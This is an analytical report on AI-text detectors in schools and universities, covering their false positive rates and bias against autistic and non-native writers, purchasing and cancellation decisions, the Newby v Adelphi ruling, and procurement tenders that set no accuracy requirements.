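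The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts by probably autistic writers and 1.5% of the others. The detector flagged shorter posts more often, and posts in the autism forums were shorter, so the researchers repeated the test on 33,216 posts, each cut to exactly 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, a gap of about five false flags per 1,000 posts. After the researchers adjusted for features such as sentence length, the odds of a flag were 50% higher for the probably autistic group.

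Perplexity doesn't explain this gap. It was about the same in both groups, or slightly higher among the probably autistic writers, and higher perplexity should make a flag less likely. So a detector can flag two groups at different rates for reasons that perplexity, its best-known measure, doesn't capture.

The evidence is limited in other ways. The researchers inferred who was autistic from the forum each person posted in, but some autistic people will have posted in the general forums. They argue that this misclassification probably hides part of the true difference, which is plausible, although differences in topic between the forums could also create a false one. They tested only one detector, OpenAI's RoBERTa model from 2019. The paired-manuscript study cites the same OpenAI work as the source of its own RoBERTa detector, yet the false positive rate was 93% on Wordvice's documents and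 below 2% on Reddit posts. The kind of text and the way each team set up the software may each explain some of that difference. In either case, a false positive rate from one study is a poor guide to the rate elsewhere.

### Tests of current products

The most useful recent evidence on commercial detectors comes from the admissions essays written before ChatGPT. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero or Pangram wrongly flagged international applicants, or applicants who had submitted scores from the TOEFL or IELTS English tests, more often than other applicants. They contrast this with the 2023 result.

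The finding rules out a false positive rate near 61% for these applicants. It is less informative about small differences, because the detectors wrongly flagged so few essays at the strictest setting that a somewhat higher risk for one group could go unnoticed. The applicants were also applying to a competitive American master's program, so their English was probably better than that of many students in language courses.

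A university can't measure a detector's bias by counting flags, because some groups may use AI more than others. In the same data, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones in 2025. If the detector's error rates were still equal for both groups, nearly all of that difference reflected greater use of AI by international applicants, not bias.

Research on learners of English suggests otherwise. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that Stowe and colleagues tested sixteen systems in 2026 and found they labelled learners' essays as machine-written more often. *Who Writes What* (2025) used ICNALE, a collection of essays by learners of English in Asia and by native speakers, and found that a writer's proficiency and language environment consistently affected detectors' accuracy. Turnitin also used ICNALE as one of its three sources.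 Its finding of no significant gap may reflect its detector or its restriction to longer texts. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* adds that studies of unfairness usually focus on who the writer is and overlook the conditions in which they wrote. That objection applies well to the 2023 comparison of test practice with school essays.

*The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, a small study of 72 journal abstracts published by 2021, found a different pattern for each detector. Half the abstracts were by authors at institutions in five English-speaking countries, and half were by authors in countries where most people don't speak English. The study also had two AI models polish each abstract and counted how often a detector then attributed the whole text to AI.

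| | Originals flagged, native | Originals flagged, non-native | Polished versions called 100% AI, native | Polished versions called 100% AI, non-native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 8 of 72 | 18 of 72 |
| ZeroGPT | 7 of 36 | 5 of 36 | 1 of 72 | 2 of 72 |
| DetectGPT | 10 of 36 | 13 of 36 | 24 of 72 | 25 of 72 |

On the original abstracts, ZeroGPT wrongly flagged slightly more by native writers, and DetectGPT slightly more by non-native writers. Each difference was only two or three abstracts and could easily be due to chance. GPTZero made no errors, but with 36 abstracts per group, its false positive rate could still be about 8%.

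### When non-native writers use AI to correct their English

GPTZero's results on the polished abstracts suggest a different kind of unfairness. It attributed the whole text to AI for 25% of those by non-native authors and 11% of those by native authors. The difference in average scores was statistically significant (*p* = 0.036), but the evidence is weaker than the *p*-value suggests because GPTZero was one of three detectors tested and each abstract appeared twice.

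Another comparison found no such difference. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*, describe a study of letters to a dermatology journal by authors from the US and three Asian countries. After AI polished the letters for readability, detectors marked 75% to 85% of them as AI-generated, whatever the authors' language background. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, note that the detectors classed 97% to 100% of the unpolished letters as human. They also object that an American address doesn't reliably show that someone is a native English speaker, since many researchers in the US grew up elsewhere. The same objection applies to the study of 72 abstracts.

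*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* also found that polishing had a large effect. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After an AI model rewrote them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures after rewriting were 80% and 49%. The model was told to make the prose better and more human-sounding, so its changes went beyond grammar. The study did not compare native with non-native authors.

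When a detector flags an essay that a student wrote and then edited with AI, it has found a breach if the university forbids AI editing. If the university allows it, the student has done nothing wrong but still has to explain the flag. Non-native writers have more reason to use AI to edit their English, so they will receive more of these flags even from a detector that treats them the same as native writers.

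### What a buyer can infer about one product

The bias may be hard to remove completely. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) concludes that detectors trained on labelled examples largely rely on the same property as perplexity-based detectors, which is how typical a text is. If that also holds for commercial classifiers, strict thresholds may partly explain why GPTZero and Pangram show no visible gap.

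The size of the gap depends on the detector's threshold. Suppose native writers' scores follow a bell curve, and non-native writers' scores follow the same curve shifted half a standard deviation towards AI. With a threshold one standard deviation above the native average, the detector wrongly flags 16% of native writers and 31% of non-native writers. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.13% and 0.62%. The stricter threshold shrinks the gap from 15 percentage points to half a point, but the non-native writer's risk rises from twice the native writer's to nearly five times. A buyer who lowers the threshold to catch more AI writing, or who acts on "mixed" verdicts, could widen a gap that was negligible at the vendor's default setting.

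A low overall error rate does not rule out bias either. If one student in ten writes in a second language, a detector that wrongly flags 10% of their essays and none of anyone else's has an overall false positive rate of 1%, which is about the rate Turnitin promises.

A buyer also can't rely on a result for another product, because detectors gave such different verdicts on identical documents. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for comparing detectors across seven kinds of difference, including dialect and formality, describes research on detector bias as still sparse. The buyer therefore needs separate false positive rates for native and non-native writers, measured on the current version of the detector at the threshold it will use. The test essays should be known to be written by people and be as long as those the buyer's students write.

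## Why do schools buy detectors, renew them and cancel them?

Schools and universities have seldom bought a detector because of its measured error rate. Many already paid for Turnitin's plagiarism checker and could add AI detection for less than 50 cents a student. Teachers wanted help, and administrators accepted some mistakes because they expected a score only to start a conversation with the student. Institutions that cancelled often mentioned false positives, but also cost, data rights and changes in how they assess students.

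### How California's public colleges came to pay for AI detection

In 2025 reporters from CalMatters and The Markup collected Turnitin purchase records from about 60 California colleges. Undark's reprint of their investigation, *In California, Colleges Pay a Steep Price for Faulty AI Detectors* (2025), reports that they traced more than $15 million in spending across 57 institutions. That sum covers years of plagiarism checking as well as AI detection. It is only part of what the state's public colleges and universities have spent, because there are 149 of them and most of those that replied released three to seven years of records.

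The clearest figure for the price of AI detection alone comes from California State University (Cal State), where most campuses had licensed Turnitin's plagiarism checker since 2014. In 2025, Cal State paid an extra $163,000 for Turnitin's AI detector, about 15% of the roughly $1.1 million it spent on Turnitin that year.

The Markup's *Turnitin charged colleges vastly different amounts to detect plagarism* reports that most Cal State campuses at first declined the company's AI detector. Under a contract signed in March 2024, Turnitin's plagiarism checker cost $2.71 per student in 2025, and a version with AI detection cost $3.19. Only six campuses took the upgrade. Leslie Kennedy, who oversees academic technology in the chancellor's office, told the company that there was demand across the system but campuses could not afford the price. Turnitin offered a further 13% discount if she bought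 the detector for everyone. Kennedy agreed to contribute about $100,200 from her own budget, and 16 more campuses got the detector at $3.12 per student.

At that price, AI detection added 41 cents per student to the cost of the plagiarism checker. The discount lowered the price by only 7 cents, so the money from the chancellor's office probably mattered more to the campuses. In the published account, the two sides discussed price and demand, and nobody asked for a test of the detector.

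A college also could not have judged the software by its price. In 2021–22, before the detector existed, the City University of New York paid $1.79 per student for the plagiarism checker, UC Berkeley paid $2.11, and a continuing-education division at UC Irvine paid $6.50 for the same product. Michel Davidoff, who used to centralise technology purchases for Cal State, told The Markup that a customer's size and reputation routinely affect the price it pays.

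### Why colleges kept renewing

A product can stay in use at a college even after a teacher has lost interest in it. Wendy Brill-Wynkoop, a photography professor at College of the Canyons, a community college near Los Angeles, tried Turnitin in 2004 under a licence that cost $120. After a few years she had largely stopped using it. If a passage looked suspicious, she searched for a phrase on Google and showed the student the source. Then the college paid to connect Turnitin to the course software in which students hand in their work. Turnitin then scanned every assignment by default, and because the reports appeared alongside the papers she was reading, she began checking them again. The college paid almost $47,000 for Turnitin in 2025.

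When Turnitin released its detector in 2023, existing customers got it unless they asked not to. Colorado State University's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* explains that neither institutions nor instructors could turn the score off, so every essay would have received one. Colorado State and other universities in its technology consortium asked Turnitin to put them on a "suppression list". Staff there objected to having to follow the company's timetable and said teachers had no way to verify a score.

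Worry about cheating also increased sales. Turnitin contracts had already risen sharply across the US in 2020–21, when the pandemic moved teaching online. After ChatGPT was released, many instructors saw the problem firsthand. In a survey by the American Association of Colleges and Universities and Elon University, which Newsday reported in 2026, 73% of professors said they had dealt with integrity issues involving students' use of AI.

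But demand was uneven. Cal Poly San Luis Obispo had spent $171,000 on Turnitin since 2020, but cancelled its contract in 2024 because too few faculty used the software to justify the cost. Administrators at Cal State's central office, Cal State Northridge and the Los Angeles Community College District defended the licences, but told the reporters that they did not use Turnitin in the courses they sometimes teach. Adam Kaiserman, who teaches English at College of the Canyons, planned to keep using it although he didn't find it very helpful. He said the best clue to AI writing is an invented quotation, which Turnitin isn't good at catching.

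The people who approve a renewal therefore do not have to believe the detector works well. They have reason enough to renew it when some teachers want it, it is already in the course software, and removing it would save very little per student.

### Two school districts that knew about the errors

Ignorance of the research does not explain every purchase. Michigan Public's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI*, an NPR story from December 2025, describes two districts whose staff knew that detectors make mistakes.

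Broward County Public Schools in Florida, which has more than 230,000 students, was spending over $550,000 on a three-year Turnitin contract. Sherri Wilson, its director of innovative learning, said the district was "totally aware" of research showing that detectors, including Turnitin's, are not fully reliable. She valued the tool because it scans work quickly and saves teachers time. Broward also takes part in the International Baccalaureate and Cambridge programmes, which require teachers to confirm that work is the student's own. Both programmes told NPR that schools do not have to use AI detection for this. Broward replied that it had chosen Turnitin as one way to meet the requirement.

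Shaker Heights, a district of about 4,400 students outside Cleveland, paid GPTZero about $5,600 for a year's licences for 27 teachers.

| Buyer | Product | Price | Price per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal State | AI detection, added to Turnitin's plagiarism checker | $163,000 in 2025 | 41 cents per student at the 16 campuses that joined later |
| Broward County | Turnitin, including AI detection | more than $550,000 over three years | about 80 cents per student a year |
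| Shaker Heights | GPTZero | about $5,600 a year | about $207 per teacher |

At such prices, saving time is a strong argument for buying a detector. If an hour of a teacher's time costs $40, Broward's contract pays for itself once it saves teachers 72 seconds per student per year. That calculation leaves out the extra work detectors create for students. Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland whose teachers accused her of using AI on three assignments, now runs all her homework through several detectors and rewrites any sentence they flag, which adds about half an hour to each assignment. Other students told CalMatters and The Markup that they check their papers with extra detectors, and one said she adds typing errors so that her writing looks less like AI.

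### Does a score only start a conversation?

Broward responded to the research by saying that it uses Turnitin for "conversation and feedback, not grading" and that teachers make the final judgement. Vendors give the same advice. Turnitin warns on its website against using a score as the sole basis for action against a student, and Edward Tian, who runs GPTZero, told NPR that his product is not meant for punishment.

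If teachers follow that advice, a false flag leads to an awkward talk for an honest student, and even a fairly inaccurate tool can help a teacher choose which essays to read more closely. The buyer can then tolerate a higher false positive rate. This defence of the tools does not hold if teachers lower grades because of the score.

John Grady, who teaches language and literature at Shaker Heights High School, puts every essay through GPTZero. When the score is above 50%, he checks the document's revision history to see how long the student spent writing and how many edits they made. He asks the student about the flag only if they made few edits in very little time. He said that students who used AI admit it about 75% of the time, and he has them rewrite the essay for less credit. That figure is one teacher's recollection and covers only students who had already failed both checks, so it is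 weak evidence of how well the detector works alone. But the revision history doesn't depend on the prose style that GPTZero scores, so it can clear a student whom the detector wrongly flagged.

Other teachers acted on the score first. One of Ostovitz's teachers sent her a screenshot in which a detector gave a 30.76% probability that she had used AI, and docked her grade, although read literally the score meant she probably had not. She had sent a message asking the teacher to try another detector, but the teacher later said they never saw it. Two months later, after meeting with her mother, the teacher no longer believed that Ostovitz had used AI. Nilka Desiree Abbas, a native Spanish speaker at San Bernardino Valley College, received a zero and a curt message saying she had used ChatGPT, which she denied.

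*Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* (Moorhouse and Jia, 2026) reports that many institutions now treat AI detector scores as evidence in misconduct procedures, and that some set a threshold above which disciplinary action may follow.

The University of Melbourne, which offers Turnitin's detector to its staff, disputes this account of its practice. In *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, the university says critics often wrongly assume that a high score automatically leads to an allegation, and it refers to processes that limit the harm from false positives. It adds that much of the criticism concerns free online tools and not Turnitin. That distinction is fair, since detectors differ widely, but the university's first claim holds only if instructors follow the process.

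The University of Kentucky, which has no institutional licence for a detector, warns that even people who know a tool's limits can be affected by automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more authority than it deserves. Broward's awareness of the research is therefore weak evidence about what happens in its classrooms.

### How common are detector use and false accusations?

More than 40% of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 used an AI detector in 2024–25, according to a national poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, cited by NPR. Some used detectors their school had not bought. Ostovitz's teacher used one even though the district, Prince George's County, does not pay for a detector and advises staff not to rely on such tools.

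In 2024, the same group asked high-school students whether they, or anyone they knew, had been wrongly accused of using AI to cheat, and one in five said yes. The share who had been wrongly accused themselves could be much lower, because many students can know about the same case. For example, if 1 student in 100 had been wrongly accused, and each student would hear about any false accusation against 21 others, about 20% of students would answer yes. The survey also relies on students' own accounts of who was innocent, and it includes accusations that did not involve a detector.

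In a 2024 survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies young people's use of technology, Black teenagers were twice as likely as white or Latino teenagers to say that a teacher had wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated. The researchers attributed the difference partly to bias among teachers. A teacher who suspects some students more than others may check those students' essays more often, so those students would receive more false flags even if the detector had the same error rates for everyone. Scanning every essay, as Grady does, removes that source of unfairness but exposes every honest student to a possible false flag.

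Some of these disputes are about what counts as cheating. Jasmine Ruys, who oversees conduct cases at College of the Canyons, often sees students who believe they were wrongly accused but had used AI without realising it. Some had written with the paid version of Grammarly, a writing assistant that another college had bought and installed on their computers. Grammarly changed their text, and the detector that College of the Canyons had paid for then flagged it.

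### Why Washington State University cancelled

On 11 February 2026, Washington State University told its instructors that it had cancelled Turnitin's AI detector but would keep the plagiarism checker. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (2026), by vice provost Bill Davis, gives four reasons. The first is that other research universities, including UC Berkeley, Michigan State and the University of Washington, had banned the detector's use in academic integrity cases.

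The first was the number of false flags. The university had used Turnitin to analyse 148,547 assessments in the autumn of 2024. Davis applied a 1% false positive rate and estimated that Turnitin had wrongly flagged about 1,485 of them.

This estimate treats every assessment as human-written, but only human-written work can produce a false positive. Turnitin announced in July 2026 that 19.4% of student submissions in US higher education scored above 80% for AI writing, according to AAP's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate*. If AI had written that share of Washington State's assessments, about 119,700 would be human-written, and a 1% error rate would produce about 1,200 false positives. The estimate should probably be reduced by less than this, because fewer students are likely to have relied on AI in 2024.

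The 1% rate is less certain. Davis attributed a rate of 1–2% to Turnitin, while the company claims less than 1% for documents that its detector scores above 20%. At 0.2%, the same calculation gives about 300 false flags, and at 2% it gives about 3,000. Davis also did not estimate the number of correct flags, which someone deciding whether to keep the tool would want to weigh against the false ones. If AI wrote a tenth of the assessments and the detector caught 85% of those, it produced about 12,600 correct flags.

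Davis's second reason was the effect on students. The university's hearing boards had reported growing distress and anger over false accusations. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of hearing-board cases about AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence.

That figure is more informative than the estimate of 1,485, because it is based on what instructors did. University policy already barred cases based on a detector alone, but instructors brought them anyway. Some of these students may still have used AI, because "not responsible" means that the evidence was insufficient. The figure shows that the conversation defence sometimes failed at Washington State, but not how often, because Davis did not give the number of cases and the boards would not have seen flags that instructors settled by talking to the student.

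The third reason was that only instructors could see the detector's report, so a student could not notice a problem and explain it before the instructor saw the score.

In the memo ending the contract, Davis also told instructors that the university endorsed no detector, because uploading student work to an outside service could breach privacy law or students' rights in their own writing, and because tools that disguise AI text were improving. He cited research in which even people who regularly use AI and are good at recognising its prose wrongly identified human writing as AI at least 4% of the time. He acknowledged that this is worse than Turnitin's rate. Instructors who rely on their own judgement instead of the detector could therefore make more false accusations, so Davis added that suspicion alone cannot support a finding against a student.

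### What the faculty objected to

Two days later, a post on the faculty's online forum collected instructors' objections. WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* reproduces them with a reply. The university had withdrawn the tool mid-semester without warning, and instructors asked why the Faculty Senate had played no part in a decision that directly affected teaching.

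The post also argued that the administration had cancelled the detector largely because some instructors had used it in a way the administration already prohibited. Other instructors had used a flag as Broward and GPTZero recommend, as a reason to compare an essay with the student's earlier writing or to look for firmer evidence, and they were losing a useful signal because of their colleagues' misuse.

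Instructors also wanted to see the evidence of distress. They asked how the university had collected it, how representative it was, what "trust" and "wellbeing" meant in the memo, and whether some departments were more affected than others.

Their last objection was about workload. The university was subscribing to AI products and encouraging people to use them, while instructors who had to identify misuse got less support. Davis had urged them to redesign their assessments. They replied in the post that some programmes could move to in-person work, but online and writing-heavy courses could not easily do so.

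In its reply, the Senate agreed that faculty should have had more notice, but called the timing understandable because the subscription was due for renewal and the university could drop the AI function then. It also said that instructors generally did not use the detector as their only evidence. This is compatible with Davis's figure, since a small minority of the instructors who used the detector could have relied on it alone and still account for a third of the hearings.

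The faculty's argument about prohibited use is strong, but the hearing record weakens it. The rule protected students only when a board rejected the case, after they had already gone through the accusation. The university could have enforced the rule better instead of cancelling, for example by refusing to open a case until an instructor supplied a second kind of evidence. The faculty were more convincing about the distress data, because Davis reported students' complaints in the memo without saying how many there were.

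### What the Newby ruling decided

A New York trial court considered a case of this kind in January 2026. Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University, had written a history essay with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero. Oelze did not meet Newby until three days later, and on the same day he reported him for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. The meeting led to a new dispute, because Oelze recorded that Newby had admitted using Grammarly and Newby denied it.

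Newby submitted results from two other detectors that rated the essay human-written. Adelphi's academic integrity officer still found him responsible, ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop, and later rejected his appeal.

Judge Marber annulled the finding in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026) and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. After the finding, Oelze had emailed Newby to say that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and had encouraged Newby to contest the finding. Marber held that this email undermined the accusation. She also found that Adelphi had denied Newby an adviser of his choice, that the officer had ignored the two other detector results, and that an appeal to the person who made the original decision was not meaningful.

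Marber objected that the officer had not considered the other two detectors' results at all, but did not decide whether Turnitin's detector is accurate. Adelphi had called it "reliable, accurate and an important tool" in its court papers, according to Newsday, and had also relied on Oelze's experience and his view that the essay did not sound like Newby. The ruling also did not establish that the other two detectors were right. A student can try several detectors and submit only the favourable results.

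Steptoe, a law firm that advises universities, contrasts the ruling with *Yang v. Neprash*, in which a federal court upheld the University of Minnesota's procedure for expelling a doctoral student. The professor in that case had noticed, without relying on a detector, that exam answers differed from the student's earlier writing and contained ideas not covered in class. The student had received detailed notice, an advocate, a hearing and an appeal. Together the cases suggest that a university's legal risk depends heavily on how it treats the accused student. Steptoe advises universities to use a detector's flag as a lead to follow up and to let students challenge the tool's reliability.

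For a buyer, that safeguard is part of the cost of the product. Newby's family told Newsday they spent six figures on legal costs to overturn a finding whose immediate penalty was a workshop.

### Were more institutions adopting or cancelling in late 2026?

Several universities have switched off Turnitin's AI detector but kept its plagiarism checker. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) gives cost, unreliability and bias as the reasons. Waterloo is one of the few buyers known to have run its own tests of the tool. Its staff found the benefits inconclusive, and the detector scored human-written text as 100% AI more than once. This is a serious error, but the university did not publish how many texts it tested, so an error rate can't be calculated. Waterloo also concluded that no product on the market could identify AI writing effectively.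 Its evidence of unreliability came mainly from studies published in 2023 and 2024, and newer tests of Pangram and GPTZero contradict such a broad claim.

Capilano University in Canada made a similar claim when it ended its whole Turnitin licence in April 2026. It wrote that testing showed the detector to be little better than a random guess, though the university had never enabled the detector on its own campus. It also cited budget cuts, privacy and equity. So some universities have rejected detectors on evidence about as weak as the evidence others relied on when buying them.

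For other universities, accuracy was a minor reason or none at all. The University of New England in Australia turned off the AI score in February 2026 because it had redesigned its assessment. Students there may use AI freely in learning tasks but complete the tasks that verify their knowledge under controlled conditions. Curtin University, also in Australia, disabled the detector from January 2026 to foster "trust and clarity", according to its *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025), which also recommends Grammarly to students. The University of Cape Town combined concerns about accuracy with a change in assessment. Its deputy vice-chancellor told the Cape Times (2025) that detectors are widely considered unreliable, and the university adopted a framework that favours AI literacy and new forms of assessment.

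An MIT committee (2026) accepted in August that some detectors are reasonably accurate on purely AI-generated text, but recommended against relying on them. It argued that detectors are unlikely to catch a student who uses AI for an outline or one section, that they encourage students to use software that disguises AI writing, and that policing damages trust. Better accuracy on fully AI-written essays would not resolve these objections. MIT's disciplinary committee does not accept a detector's output alone as sufficient evidence.

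Some British universities have begun to leave Turnitin altogether. *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the University of Southampton will not renew its contract after the 2026–27 academic year because, the university said, the proposed terms would have let the company train AI services on student work. *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster will also leave in 2027 and that several others are considering it. Newcastle shared Southampton's concern about data. Turnitin replied that it trains a classifier to recognise AI writing but no generative model. Westminster is leaving because it found the plagiarism checker largely ineffective against AI-written work, and the AI detector inconclusive and prone to false positives. The shared contract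 made the detector easy to add, but it also means that a university can drop the detector because it objects to the terms or no longer values the plagiarism checker.

News coverage makes it hard to judge the balance between cancellations and renewals. The headline of an AFP story in Digital Journal (2026), *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors*, suggests that universities in general are giving detectors up. But cancellations are more likely to make the news, because a university usually has to tell its staff and students when it cancels and has nothing to announce when it renews. Turnitin had more than 16,000 institutional customers in 2025, so even 50 cancellations would be only about 0.3% of them. In *AI Detectors in College Classrooms*, published the same month as the AFP story, Sharkey (2026) wrote that in her experience colleges were increasingly connecting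 Turnitin and Pangram to Canvas, a widely used course platform, where Pangram scans submissions automatically. This is one lecturer's impression, but the same arrangement brought Brill-Wynkoop back to Turnitin.

Some teachers also want a better detector. Anna Mills writes in *A brief update* that she still uses detection alongside other strategies, and that she asked her employer, the College of Marin in California, to vet Pangram after hearing that it might be more accurate. If a college refuses such a request, its teachers may still use detectors on their own, as one teacher did in Prince George's County. The college would then not control which product they choose or what threshold they apply.

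## How do institutional buyers judge a vendor's claims?

Institutions judge vendors of AI assurance tools mainly on price, features, experience, data security and fit with the software they already have. They could ask for evidence of accuracy at every step of a purchase, but two large tenders in 2024 required AI detection without setting any limit on its errors. Officials who ask vendors for performance figures often get none, or get figures they can't interpret.

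### From the stated need to the renewal

An institution making a large purchase usually starts by stating what it needs. It then publishes a request for proposals, which describes what vendors should offer and how it will score their bids. Staff score the bids, watch the finalists demonstrate their products and sometimes try out the products. The institution then signs a contract, which it may later renew.

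Ohio University's *Plagiarism Detection Tool Evaluation Project* gives the dates of one such purchase. The university surveyed staff and students in late May 2024, formed an 11-member committee in June, and took bids from 21 August to 11 September. Finalists gave demonstrations in mid-October, and the university planned to let staff and students test the products until 10 November. In August 2025, more than 14 months after the survey, the university announced that it had chosen Turnitin, which already held the contract.

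Buyers could set an accuracy requirement in the first step, the statement of need. In a tender listed by BidNet Direct, a website for public contracts, a Virginia school district asked for a plagiarism and AI detection tool that would let schools "easily determine if students are writing and submitting original work". That wording presupposes that such a tool works. The district could have required bidders to show that their tools wrongly flag no more than 1 in 100 of the essays its students write themselves. The College of Charleston's tender, summarised in HigherGov's *Turnitin Plagiarism Software*, specified Turnitin by name and so did not invite a comparison between products.

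In the request for proposals, a buyer can ask what a detector's false positive and false negative rates are, what threshold and kind of text they apply to, and who measured them. The buyer can then award points for the answers. During a trial, staff can count the detector's errors by testing it on essays whose origin they know. Testing it on ordinary coursework mostly shows them how easy it is to use. Some buyers get no trial. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports that cities had to sign a contract before they could use AI systems that vendors kept behind a paywall.

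The contract determines what counts as failure. When Mississippi State University sought a plagiarism and AI detection tool in 2024, it reserved the right to end the contract on 30 days' notice if the vendor violated the terms. Under such a clause, a university can leave over a high rate of false flags only if the terms set a maximum rate. A contract can also require new test results whenever the vendor changes its model. This would be useful to Ohio University, which will keep Turnitin until 2030, according to its announcement *OHIO announces continued Turnitin access through 2030* (2025).

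At renewal, a buyer can draw on its own experience with the tool. Oregon State University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in September 2023 after using and testing it for several months (Oregon State University, *Turnitin AI Detection Disabled*, 2023). Baylor University let the feature expire that December because of uncertainty, mainly about its accuracy (Baylor University, *Turnitin AI Expiration*). Turnitin had added the detector to a product both universities already used, so they could judge it only afterward.

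But institutions can also renew a contract without discussing detection. A British institution that renewed Turnitin for £66,355 in 2024 gave its reasons in a notice on Contracts Finder (2024), the UK government's site for public contracts. It said that no other vendor offered the same grading and feedback tools, that no rival product worked with its course platform, Aula, and that staff could not set or grade coursework without the renewal. The institution therefore had good reason to renew even if Turnitin's AI detector was inaccurate.

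### What the tenders scored

Mississippi State University's *Academic Integrity Detection Software Solution for Canvas* (2024) is a request for proposals for a three-year contract. The last item in its list of technical requirements is "Should include AI detection on all submitted works". The university did not specify how accurate the detection should be. It did ask for reports within an hour on average and an interface that met a named accessibility standard, and it required vendors to import student papers from its existing Turnitin database.

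Ontario's schools, colleges and universities can buy through OECM, a non-profit that negotiates joint contracts. When OECM sought new bids in *Plagiarism Detection Software and Related Services* (2024), about 42 institutions were using its existing agreements for plagiarism software. The table shows how the two buyers divided their points, with OECM's 1,000 points converted to percentages.

| What earned points | Mississippi State | OECM |
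|---|---|---|
| Price | 25% | 40% |
| Company's experience and references | 35% | 5% |
| Software features | part of the 30% below | 30% |
| Operation plan, ease of use and services | 30% | 12%, for training, support, maintenance and reporting |
| Integration with the course platform | 10% | part of software features |
| Security and encryption | required, no separate points | 10% |
| Environmental and social policies | none | 3% |
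| Accuracy of AI detection | no separate points | no separate points |

Evaluators may still have given some credit for accuracy. Mississippi State's evaluators could have rewarded a good detector under services, and OECM divided each category's points further in its online tendering system, possibly including some for accuracy. But suppose two bids to Mississippi State had differed only in price and accuracy, with one detector wrongly flagging 1% of honest essays and the other 10%. The published criteria would not have required evaluators to score the detectors differently, so the cheaper bid could have won.

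OECM devoted a section of its tender to AI, but wrote much of it as if AI detection were a form of plagiarism checking. It asked for software that detects AI use while comparing the text with a large database of existing material, to ensure a "thorough and accurate assessment of potential instances of plagiarism". A database can reveal a copied source, but an essay newly written by a chatbot usually has no such source. OECM did not ask how often the software is wrong about who wrote such an essay.

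OECM did ask the right questions about security, requiring vendors to state what type of testing they carried out, who did it and how often. It also noted that a vendor could make its accessibility claims more credible by hiring outside experts to check them. If OECM had asked for testing details and outside checks on the detector, the buyers would have known whether anyone independent had measured its error rates.

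OECM signed agreements with Identific, StrikePlagiarism.com and Turnitin. Its *Agreement Highlights* (2025), a summary for prospective buyers, gives one description for all three, which says that the software identifies AI-generated content "with advanced algorithms". An institution can't use that to choose between the products. It can ask the suppliers for more information before signing its own agreement, which gives it another chance to request error rates. It would find little independent evidence to compare those rates with, because the tests by Jabarian and Imas, Epoch AI, and Isley and colleagues didn't include any of the three companies' detectors.

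Ohio State University has published less about its decision. *Turnitin Confirmed as Ohio State's Enterprise Anti-Plagiarism Tool* (2024) reports that five companies responded to the university's tender and two met the minimum requirements. A committee of faculty and staff, including a representative of the body that handles academic misconduct, scored both and gave Turnitin the higher score. The announcement does not list the criteria, but it mentions privacy, security and an "excellent" usability rating from instructors and students as advantages. In particular, Turnitin could not use Ohio State's submissions to train its AI models. The University of Southampton later decided to stop using Turnitin over this issue.

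Ohio State's tender was for a plagiarism checker and the announcement does not mention an AI detector, so the case does not show that the university ignored the accuracy of AI detection. It is still relevant because a committee can choose the better plagiarism checker on good grounds and then, as Turnitin's customers did in 2023, receive an AI detector it never compared with a rival.

In March 2026, Kent State University sought a platform for detecting plagiarism and AI-assisted writing. Civic IQ's *Purchase Of An Academic Integrity Tool* (2026) lists product quality, past performance and payment terms among the evaluation criteria. "Quality" could cover error rates, but evaluators would have to decide whether it did. Mississippi State and OECM had few good independent tests to consult in 2024. By March 2026, Jabarian and Imas had published false positive rates for three commercial detectors,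 so Kent State could have asked bidders for comparable results.

### Security credentials and proof of accuracy

Both 2024 tenders mention a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses how a company protects its customers' data, and HECVAT, a questionnaire that vendors complete for universities about their security and privacy practices. A New York university's tender on BidNet Direct for a plagiarism and AI detection tool starts with the location of the data centres, which must be in the United States, and how users sign in. In a tender for another tool on the same site, a school district considered only products with a certificate for privacy and compatibility with other software.

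Universities have good reasons to check a vendor's privacy and security documents. American law protects student records, a data breach can affect every student, and an administrator can verify that a vendor has the right document without knowing how the software works. But these documents do not show whether the software flags essays correctly, so a vendor could encrypt every essay and store it in the right country while still flagging honest students at random.

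The University of Texas at Austin is unusually strict about buying AI detectors. Its *AI Detection Software Guidance* classes them as high-risk software, citing risks to students' privacy and intellectual property, and forbids instructors to use one on student work without a university contract or purchase order. The conditions for a contract also cover security and accessibility, but not error rates. A department could therefore meet the stated conditions with a product whose accuracy nobody had tested, even though the university does not endorse detectors and advises staff to rely on course design instead.

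A security audit may be the only technical review a detector gets, even though it doesn't show that the detector is accurate. Johnson and colleagues found that city IT departments typically checked software for security, usability, ease of set-up and compatibility with existing systems. They seldom asked whether it worked, because reviewers of ordinary software tend to assume that the developers programmed it correctly. That assumption is reasonable for a gradebook, where a wrong total is easy to notice, but less so for a detector, because a wrong flag looks the same as a right one.

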